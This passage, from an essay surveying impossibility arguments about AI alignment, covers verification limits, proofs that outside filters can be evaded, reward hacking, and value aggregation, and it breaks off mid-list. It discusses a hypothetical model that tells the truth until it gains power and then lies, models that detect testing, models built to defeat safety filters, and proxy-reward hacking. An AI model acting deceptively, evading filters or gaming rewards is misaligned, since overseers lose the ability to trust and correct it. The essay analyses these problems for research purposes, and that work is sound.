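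Testing a language model is much harder than finding the threshold in the example, because the model's inputs do not lie on one line and nobody knows where the dangerous ones are. A tester who sees a model behave well on one prompt learns very little about how it will behave on others. The threshold example does not show this, however, so it has to be argued from facts about language models.

### Reading the parameters

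All of this testing is black-box, meaning that the verifier can only run the classifier and observe its outputs. A white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. It is always correct and finishes in one step, so it is sound, complete and tractable at once, in the same example that Agarwal uses to illustrate the trilemma.

Agarwal's definitions permit such a verifier, because they make the system the input to the verification procedure and measure running time against the size of the system's parameters. But the proof of the statistical barrier assumes that the verifier must reach the same verdict on any two systems that give the same test results. A white-box verifier can reach different verdicts, because it can distinguish 0.04 from 0.06. The theorem as proved therefore covers only black-box testing.

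The trilemma still holds for white-box verifiers of ReLU networks because of the semantic barrier, but only if P ≠ NP. Agarwal says the two barriers are independent, so the statistical one would remain even if P = NP. That is true for a tester who can only run the system. But if P = NP, a verifier with access to the parameters could check in polynomial time the properties that Katz and colleagues studied.

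An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model therefore faces the full statistical barrier, while the model's developer, who has the parameters, does not. But the developer cannot yet make much use of this advantage. We know what the single number θ means, whereas a frontier model has a vast number of parameters and nobody can identify the ones that make it aligned.

### What each pair of properties allows

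Agarwal shows that verifiers can have any two of the three properties and treats the trilemma as a guide to what a safety claim should specify.

| Properties kept | Example | What the verifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | Speed: the time can grow exponentially, though the solvers are practical for moderate-sized parts such as embedded controllers |
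| Sound and tractable | Bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output | Coverage: it certifies behaviour only over a limited region of inputs |
| Complete and tractable | Passing every system that scores well enough on a proxy | Soundness: it can pass misaligned systems |

Agarwal puts benchmarks, reward scores and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) in the last row. This is generous, because a proxy can also reject an aligned system, such as one that gives honest answers that raters dislike. Agarwal acknowledges that these methods are complete only with respect to the proxy. A verifier that passes everything is complete and tractable, but it would pass a classifier with θ = 0.99. Similarly, one that rejects everything is sound and tractable. It would be more useful to know how much of the missing property a verifier can recover, which can't be determined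 from the trilemma alone.

Agarwal tried to measure this on a small network with two inputs, 32 ReLUs and one output. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal checked it using interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each unit's possible values, layer by layer. If the lowest possible output is at least 0.5, every input in the region is safe. The method can certify infinitely many inputs at once, which no amount of black-box testing can do.

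Agarwal applied the method to ten nested boxes covering 4% to 100% of the safe region. The method certified the boxes covering up to 49% but was inconclusive on the larger ones. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

Agarwal takes this shortfall as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the barrier, as proved, does not apply to interval bound propagation, which reads the network's parameters. There are also simpler explanations for the shortfall. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have produced outputs below 0.5 somewhere in the region, in which case the verifier was right not to certify all of it. Interval bound propagation is also imprecise. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, it calculates that x − x is between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated.

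An exact check would have been easy. Each ReLU switches on or off along a line in the two-dimensional space of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a computer could check them all almost instantly. Exact checking takes much more computation in networks with many inputs and layers, where the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

### Filtering a model from outside

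Developers who cannot verify a model might instead add filters that block harmful prompts and answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters cannot always work.

Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and lacks full access to its internals. The filter must let through nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones. For any such source, they show that some model can be made to produce harmful answers by a set of prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that take at least a certain amount of computing time to solve. Other versions of the theorem cover more powerful filters, but in those the model cooperates with malicious users.

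Filtering answers has a similar limit. For every model, there is a standard of harm and a variant with about the same running time whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter uses more computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues also derive a limit on filters that rewrite prompts, assuming a sufficiently robust watermarking scheme exists.

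They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. This is a method-bound claim, since it leaves open methods that use the model's internals. It is also a claim about what filters can guarantee for every model, because the proofs construct special models for which filtering fails. For filters on answers, the proofs also construct the standard of harm. Filters might still work well on the models and harms we actually have.

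Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived but reply that weaknesses in cryptography often look contrived until somebody exploits them. In 2016, attackers used one such weakness to steal over 60 million dollars from programs on Ethereum, a blockchain. Their reply is a good reason to worry about a model from an untrusted source, since its maker may have designed it to defeat filters. Developers who trained the model themselves have less reason to worry, although they cannot rule out that training produced something similar.

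One way around the main theorem is to use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that developers would then have to align the filter too, and might as well use it instead of the model. But banks often require two employees to approve a large payment, even if either could have handled it alone, because corrupting both is harder than corrupting one. A second model could be useful for the same reason, if the two are unlikely to fail together.

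### Advice that helps both sides

Even a filter that interpreted every prompt correctly might not be able to identify who sent it. A question about how an attack works could come from someone who wants to prevent it or someone who wants to carry it out. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether an AI system could choose advice that helps only the first person.

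The model is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, so whatever one gains the other loses. The AI can calculate the best strategy for either player. Both players have limited computing power, and the attacker has at least as much as the defender. The AI cannot tell them apart, so it gives both the same advice. Under these assumptions, if the advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker find his.

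In almost every zero-sum game, anyone who knows one player's best strategy can find the other's by solving a set of linear equations. Researchers believe that this is easier than solving the game from scratch, in that many computers in parallel can speed it up far more. If that belief is wrong, the attacker may not need the advice, and the trade-off has nothing to do with the AI.

Mattsson and colleagues also give an example that depends on P ≠ NP. A defender has guards of different strengths to divide between two targets. Deciding whether their total strength can be split exactly in half is NP-complete. Under the rules of the game, the attacker should choose the left target two-thirds of the time if an equal split exists and half the time if it doesn't. Any advice that gives the defender her best strategy also reveals which case applies, so the attacker can use it to work out what to do.

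The advice may still help a defender who would otherwise have defended herself badly, even though her attacker can also read it. In a zero-sum game, her best strategy guarantees a certain average result no matter what the attacker does, even if he knows the strategy.

The AI can also help the defender more by withholding some information. In one game that Mattsson and colleagues construct, telling both players everything gives the defender an average payoff of 1/2, the same as no advice. If the AI reveals the facts only when they favour her, her average rises to 3/4. Outside zero-sum games, even private advice can leave the defender worse off. In another example, the attacker expects the AI to help her and changes his strategy, which reduces her payoff from 3 to 2.

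The most direct solution is to drop the assumption that the AI cannot tell its users apart. Developers already restrict some frontier models to approved organisations, and a model could ask questions that a real defender could answer more easily than an attacker. Attackers can lie, so how well this works depends on what the developer can verify. Mattsson and colleagues also stress that they chose zero-sum games because helping and harming are easy to define there, not because most real conflicts are zero-sum.

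### When an assumption turns out to be false

Many of these theorems depend on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, researchers learned that one widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is false.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition in the formula involves three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2^n steps. Better algorithms were known, but they still took exponential time. Under ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, exponential time is unavoidable because there is some constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

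Fortnow explains the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor, 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than cn for any fixed positive c, so ETH is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. A stronger hypothesis, SETH, implies ETH, so it is also false.

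The new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, so P may still differ from NP. In November, Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Fortnow describes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The result concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials, and P versus NP itself remains open.

A bound that depended on ETH may still be true, but it now needs other support. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

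The refutation also doesn't make checking any faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the SAT solvers engineers already use.

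At least one result about alignment training did depend on the hypothesis. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) studied how efficiently a language model can learn from rewards. They proved that, under a version of ETH for algorithms that make random choices, training methods that explore using only models of a particular simple form cannot be efficient in both reward data and computing time. The new algorithm refutes that version of ETH as well.

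Their main lower bound is unaffected. Under that bound, training needs many samples if the original model rarely produces good answers. The proof works by counting samples and does not assume ETH. Neither theorem is a claim that alignment is impossible.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used ETH to show that known methods for checking one property of ReLU networks were close to the best possible in how their running time grows with the numbers of layers and inputs. The refutation of ETH invalidates that argument, but it doesn't affect the proof that checking ReLU networks is NP-hard, which never used ETH.

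| Result | Unproved assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | None | None |
| Statistical barrier, for black-box testing | None | None |
| No fast exact verifier for ReLU networks | P ≠ NP | None |
| Main limits on filters in Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles exist | None |
| Limit on simple training methods in Foster and colleagues | Randomised version of ETH | Loses its support |
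| Cost of checking ReLU networks by layers and inputs | ETH | Loses its support |

A proof that P = NP would weaken this case much more. It would remove the semantic barrier for ReLU networks and break the cryptography behind the limits on filters, but Rice's theorem would still hold. Verification might also still be slow, since a polynomial algorithm can be too slow to use.

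## The case that human values cannot be learned or combined

The arguments from undecidability and from the difficulty of checking assume that somebody has already specified what an AI system should do. Other critics doubt that anyone can specify this. Some argue that no amount of evidence can reveal what a machine has learned or what a person values. Others argue that even if we knew everyone's values, we could not combine them into one alignment target.

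### Endlessly many functions fit the tests

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, calls alignment "a fool's errand" in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), which summarises his proof in the journal *AI & Society*. A language model has learned a function that turns situations into responses. Researchers can observe its responses in only a tiny share of those situations, and never in the ones that matter most, because no model has yet had power over humanity.

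Arvan compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit every observation made before that date, so no test before then could distinguish them. The date has since passed without incident, but the same problem arises if the date is changed to 2030.

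The argument draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

If this problem makes alignment impossible, it makes much else impossible too, because finite evidence also fits the theory that bread will become poisonous next week or that a friend of thirty years will betray us tomorrow. Arvan wants society to control AI as it does people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. This remedy has the same problem, because any evidence that AI systems respond to deterrence will be finite and will also fit a system that stops responding in 2030. If finite evidence is enough to justify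 relying on deterrence, Arvan needs a further reason why it is not enough for alignment.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports Arvan's claim that a model is always far more likely to depart later from an apparently aligned function than to keep to it, because there are infinitely many misaligned functions. But counting functions does not tell us how likely training is to produce each one. Of all the functions that fit a cat-recognition program's training pictures, exactly half give the wrong label for any given new picture. If training picked among them at random, the program would do no better on new pictures than a coin toss, but such programs do very well.

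We therefore need something other than the data to choose between the hypotheses. We know of nothing in the chemistry of emeralds that would change their colour on a particular date. With people, we can draw on our own minds and a long record of how others behave. We have less to draw on with AI. Arvan's example is also more plausible than grue emeralds, because an agent with hidden aims has a reason to behave well until it can act on them, as embezzlers do. Arvan adds that models can already detect when researchers are testing them.

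Developers can also gather evidence about models that nobody can gather about people, by putting the same model through thousands of staged situations and by reading and altering its internal state. A model that follows Arvan's second function must keep track of the date or of its own power, and researchers could look for that. Arvan replies that studies of a model's internals also cover only a tiny sample of situations. He is right, and this rules out certainty, but whether such evidence can justify enough confidence is an empirical question that his proof doesn't settle. His argument about the stakes is stronger, since a scientist can correct a mistaken theory but we might not get a second chance with a powerful AI. That is a reason to demand better evidence before giving a system power, but it doesn't show that no evidence would be good enough.

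### The tea-drinker who might love coffee

Developers also have to infer what people value, usually from the choices people make. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function, a score for each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the reward function cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what the person wants into what they do, and includes all their good sense and biases. The machine observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

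Suppose that Alice always orders tea. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | +1 | −1 | Picks the drink with the highest reward |
| Perfectly irrational coffee-lover | −1 | +1 | Picks the drink with the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Orders tea whatever the rewards are |

The second explanation reverses both parts of the first, the planner p and the reward function R. Given any reward function, the planner −p does what p would do given the negative of that function. The two minus signs therefore cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). Both explanations make the same prediction about every choice Alice will ever face, so watching her for longer cannot help to tell them apart. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and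 produces that behaviour.

The difference matters once a machine has to order for her. If it brings tea and she loves coffee, she gets −1 when she could have had +1, a shortfall of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected shortfall to 1 whichever drink she loves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that a machine with no other information cannot guarantee an expected shortfall below half the worst possible one.

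Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and find that choosing the simplest explanation does not help identify a person's values. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, so the reversed version is almost as simple. The creature of habit may even be simpler than the truth, because a true account of someone has to include the size of each bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that reversal adds little complexity in any reasonable programming language, but only conjecture that the true account is more complex than the creature of habit.

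Choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires a "normative assumption", an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. One example is that people usually pick the drink they like when they know what is on offer. A perfectly irrational coffee-lover would say that she wanted tea, so even asking Alice requires the assumption that people usually mean what they say.

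Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must already share many of these assumptions, since the theorem applies to them too and they still often agree about what somebody wants. Developers can build the assumptions into a machine, or train it on the large body of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour. The assumptions needed to understand people are therefore easier to obtain than those needed to trust a new kind of machine. But people don't share all of them, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and experts disagree about which choices are rational.

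Evidence from inside the mind could also help us learn someone's values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that he can beat only if he holds two tens. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and trust the odds, which suggest he doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and trust his confident manner, which suggests he does. The two goals are opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it calculated the odds or studied Bob, provided we knew what its variables stood for. Their theorem therefore supports a claim only about learning from behaviour, which is that nobody can learn values this way without further assumptions.

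### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Any reward function that developers infer or write down will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising such a proxy can never make things worse. Let J be the average score that a policy earns. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

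J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but raising its proxy score never reduces the number of clean rooms.

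That holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Now let it act at random.

| Policy | Proxy score (attic and bedroom) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score and almost halves the true score, so the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a machine can choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that score every policy the same.

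The reason is geometric. Policies can be pictured as points on a map, with contour lines joining those that have the same score. Average scores are linear in how often the machine takes each action, so each reward function has straight, parallel contours. If the proxy's contours cross those of the true reward, there is always a direction that raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. The same is true among policies that already score well, because they also fill an area of the map. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always a useful proxy that is imperfect but unhackable.

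Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is demanding. A proxy for washing dishes would count as hackable because a robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead, even though training is unlikely to discover that option. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, in which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a worse true score than some baseline, such as ordinary human driving. An imperfect proxy can pass that test. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the policies available or the amount of optimisation, or use methods that do not maximise a reward, such as imitation. This claim, too, applies only to certain methods, and experiments are needed to measure how often real training goes wrong in this way.

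### Three people and three answers

Now suppose developers know exactly what each person wants. Three parents on a school committee have to decide what an AI tutor should do when a pupil asks about extreme diets. It can answer plainly, answer with a warning, or refuse.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Answer | Warn | Refuse |
| Ben | Warn | Refuse | Answer |
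| Chloe | Refuse | Answer | Warn |

Chloe wants the tutor to refuse, and thinks a warning would only make the diet sound exciting. Ana and Chloe prefer a plain answer to a warning, Ana and Ben prefer a warning to a refusal, and Ben and Chloe prefer a refusal to a plain answer. So whatever the tutor does, two of the three parents would prefer the same alternative.

This is a Condorcet cycle. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

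The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, no method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking meets all of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How one might relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works whatever rankings people hold. | Rely on people's rankings having some structure. |
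| Social ordering | The result ranks all the options, without cycles. | Leave some options unranked. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the result. | Few people would give this up. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result for X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y. | Count how high people rank each option, or how strongly they feel. |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's preferences always prevail. | Let each user decide in matters that affect nobody else. |

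People question independence more often than Arrow's other conditions. Suppose the committee gives each option two points for a first choice and one for a second. All three options get three points, which is a reasonable result for a three-way disagreement. If Ben then decides that a plain answer is better than a refusal, the plain answer rises to four points and beats the warning, which still has three, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether a plain answer is better than a warning. This violates Arrow's condition, but many people would find it acceptable, since Ben now dislikes plain answers less than he did.

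Unlike Turing's theorem, Arrow's has moral premises. It proves that no method is fair if fairness requires all five conditions. Someone who thinks fairness does not require independence can accept the proof and still believe that fair methods exist. To conclude from the theorem that alignment is impossible, a critic must give a normative argument for the conditions.

It may also be possible to restrict the domain. The tutor's options lie on a line from permissive to restrictive. Preferences are single-peaked if everyone has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces no cycles. Chloe's preferences are not single-peaked, because she likes both ends better than the middle. If she came to prefer a warning to a plain answer, the warning would beat each of the other options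 by two votes to one. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no rearrangement of the line makes the original rankings single-peaked. Each option is somebody's last choice, but nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last. Many moral disagreements have more than one dimension, so developers cannot count on this solution.

Another response is to demand less of the result. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes that AI systems follow only the preferences on which society generally agrees and treat everything else as open. The three parents agree on nothing so far, but they would all reject a tutor that made up medical facts, so the tutor should not do that. This sets a minimum standard and leaves the disputed cases to someone's discretion. Drawing lots is also possible. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects a training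 method called Nash learning from human feedback with a voting rule that picks an option at random, using carefully chosen probabilities. In a symmetrical cycle like this one, each option would have a one-in-three chance.

### Ranking whole populations

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, accepts that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare one person's preferences with another's. Machines might be able to make such comparisons, but not from behaviour alone. Someone who cared ten times as much about everything would make the same choices, so a machine needs another normative assumption to decide how much weight to give each person.

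Eckersley relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to rank populations. These apply even to one person's moral views. The simplest one that Eckersley describes takes four steps. The numbers are only illustrative, and a welfare of 1 means a life barely worth living.

1. Start with population A, ten million people with a welfare of 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a vast number of people with a welfare of 1. Everyone in A is better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the new population, A+, is no worse than A.
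2. In population B, the same number of people as in A+ all have a welfare of 2. B is far more equal, so if there are enough newcomers it is at least as good as A+.
3. In population C, the same number of people all have a welfare of 3. Everyone is better off than in B, so C is better than B.
4. C must therefore be better than A. But most people also believe that a flourishing population such as A is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, including C.

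No consistent ranking respects all four judgments. Eckersley argues that this already matters for systems that allocate medical care, since the same theorems apply to the measures health services use to weigh length of life against quality. Learning the ranking from people does not solve the problem, because people make all four judgments.

Eckersley proposes making the machine uncertain. It could leave some comparisons open, but it would have to leave at least two open, because any three of the four judgments above settle the fourth. Or it could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every consistent ranking violates at least one judgment in a cycle of n, so the probabilities of violating each judgment add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/n or more. In this example, the machine must accept a 25% or greater chance of violating at least one particular judgment. Eckersley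 admits that it may then be unclear how the machine should act. It could ask a person, do nothing or choose at random, but none of these is ideal.

These theorems also apply only to people who accept their premises. Some philosophers reject the last judgment and hold that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better, so they face no cycle. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that view into a machine while people disagree so deeply, which is a reasonable position but again a normative one. Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should not maximise a single fixed ranking of outcomes, which leaves other designs open.

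### One reward function for many people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines people's preferences whenever several people rate a model's answers. The usual method gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

It then finds the rewards that make the actual ratings most likely. This treats disagreement between raters as noise, as if they were all measuring the same thing and sometimes made mistakes.

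Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the method can fail two basic standards when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. The first is Arrow's Pareto condition. The second is that the method should choose a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if one is available.

A method can override a unanimous preference when people agree for different reasons. Suppose two answers are almost the same, except that one is slightly less detailed and slightly more polite. Most raters like detail but care far more about politeness, while the rest dislike detail, so all of them prefer the politer answer. But the method's weights are set mainly to fit ratings of other answers, which differ much more. It can end up with a positive weight for detail and too little for politeness, and so rank the politer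 answer lower. Developers could avoid this by averaging the raters' own weights, since if every rater's weights rank an answer higher, their average does too, but raters reveal only which answers they prefer, not their weights.

Ge and colleagues also designed a method that meets both standards and runs in polynomial time. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it chooses the answer with the highest count among those that some set of weights could put there without overriding a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a related algorithm that handles real ratings, including those with Condorcet cycles, and violates the two standards less often than the usual method does.

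The original result therefore shows a flaw in one family of methods. It also applies to a simplified version of those methods in which the features are fixed, while developers usually train the features along with the weights. Ge and colleagues mention earlier research in which the usual method respected unanimous preferences when rewards could take any form.

### Choosing a procedure

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that developers cannot avoid moral philosophy by asking people what they want and combining the answers. Developers still have to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. These are moral decisions, so combining preferences "merely relocates" the moral problem, often to where it is harder to see.

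One example is a moderation system that has to decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The photograph is an important historical document, but it also shows a child in distress who is now an adult. Suppose three moderators agree to keep it only if it is both historically important and compatible with her dignity.

| | Important? | Compatible with her dignity? | Keep it? |
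|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second moderator | Yes | No | No |
| Third moderator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system keeps the picture if it combines the moderators' views on each consideration, but removes it if it combines their verdicts. The moderators' opinions are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which procedure is right.

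Baum and Slavkovik are right that no procedure is morally neutral, but some may still be good enough. Gabriel describes a democratic approach, in which people arrive at principles through discussion, voting and civic engagement. Arrow's theorem applies to those votes, but it also applies to elections whose results people already accept. Discussion may also help, because people can change their rankings or find new options. The economist Amartya Sen has long promoted what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls a "possibilist" interpretation of the field, which uses conditions like Arrow's to find workable procedures. Who is entitled to choose the procedure for AI is a separate dispute about legitimacy.

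### Values that change along the way

All of these methods assume that people's values stay the same while the machine learns them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption. Its model has a separate reward function for each set of values a person might come to hold, and the machine's actions can change which values the person holds. An evening that is good by the values someone had in January can then be bad by the values they have in June.

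Imagine a system that recommends entertainment to a man who currently values an evening with a novel at 5 and an evening of short videos at 2. After one evening of videos, his tastes change, and from then on he values an evening with a novel at 1 and an evening of videos at 8.

| Ten evenings of | By his original values | By his later values | By his values at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 50 | 10 | 50 |
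| Videos | 20 | 80 | 74 |

A system that maximises a user's satisfaction at the time will recommend videos that change his values. This change is a serious loss by his original values but a great improvement by his later ones. The paper argues that existing alignment methods may systematically reward this kind of influence.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar danger, in which an advertising system manipulates people into buying something and then infers from the sales that they like it. More generally, a machine that maximises someone's inferred rewards may do best by giving them desires that are easier to satisfy. Großmann calls the wider problem "performative target shift" and suggests that everyday contact with AI systems could gradually make people more willing to let AI act on its own. If that happened, a system could become better aligned with public values even though its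 developers had not changed it.

This argument shows that "what people value" is an incomplete alignment target, because someone must also specify the time at which they value it. Developers could use the values people held before the system influenced them, but that rule would count against a tutor that taught a child to love mathematics. They could instead allow only changes in values that the person would approve of both before and after. That would rule out turning the novel-reader into a video-watcher, since he would have objected beforehand, but it would also rule out some changes that people resist at first and are later grateful for. Choosing between these rules is a moral decision that someone would still have to make even if a machine had a complete record of every value a person would ever hold.

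## The case that a weaker mind cannot govern a stronger one

Some critics would expect alignment to fail even if somebody had settled what people value and when they have to value it, because an AI system might become far more intelligent than the people trying to control it. None of their three main arguments is a proof, since each depends on premises about minds, machines or evolution that an opponent can dispute.

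### Subproblems with no solution

Lifeboat Foundation's *The Man Who Proved We Can't Control AI* (2026) presents Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His main argument, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), has two premises.

1. To control an advanced AI, people would have to solve certain subproblems.
2. Researchers in several fields have proved that those subproblems have no solution.
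3. So nobody can control an advanced AI, and a solution would mean that "multiple established results are wrong".

The conclusion follows only if the subproblems in the two premises are the same. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no method using only a straightedge and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. But those tools can divide a right angle that way, so the theorem doesn't affect a carpenter who only needs to divide right angles.

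Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs. He accepts in theory the reply that developers can choose which program to build, but he doubts that it will help. He estimates that a leading machine learning conference draws 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, so safety-minded researchers are about 1% of the field. Even if each were ten times as productive as other researchers, he gives them at most a 9% chance of building the first general AI. That leaves a 91% chance of "having to deal with an arbitrary AI". This is a forecast about who will build the system, and hiring could change it. It also uses "arbitrary" more loosely than Rice's theorem does, since a program whose makers ignored safety is still one particular program, however hard it is to check.

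Another of Yampolskiy's results concerns fairness. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In each of two groups of 100 people, it flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. If 50 people in one group will reoffend, it flags 40 of them and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are correct. If 20 people in the other group will reoffend, it flags 16 of them and 16 others, so only half its flags are correct. The software cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags for the two groups unless they reoffend at the same rate or it never makes a mistake. But the same limit applies to a human judge, and software that applied whichever definition of fairness the court chose would still be under the court's control.

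The good regulator theorem bears more directly on whether a weaker mind can govern a stronger one. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that the simplest regulator that does its job as well as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. However, the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and control often takes much less. A thermostat keeps a room warm without modelling the movement of the air. A patient who understands nothing about surgery can stop a brilliant surgeon from operating by refusing to sign the consent form. A superintelligence might talk the patient into signing, but the theorem does not imply that it could.

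Yampolskiy's second argument relies less on other fields. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
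| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger needs exercise |

He argues that explicit control fails because an AI cannot obey the order "Disobey!", and that delegated control leaves people with no control. The two kinds in between, he says, trade safety against control and guarantee neither. The order "Disobey!" shows that no agent can obey every order. But the same is true of soldiers, and a commander does not lose control of an army when a soldier asks what an order meant.

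Yampolskiy sets out to prove that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He allows that a compromise between them could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". To conclude that the problem is unsolvable, he needs the further premise that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when human existence is at stake. This is a normative claim about how much risk is acceptable, and it is hard to believe, because a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is much better than a one-in-ten chance.

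### Predicting a more intelligent system

*Pessimism about AI Safety* (Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2023) argues that the alignment problem depends on a more basic problem of prediction, which may have no solution.

1. To align a system, developers must be able to predict whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes.
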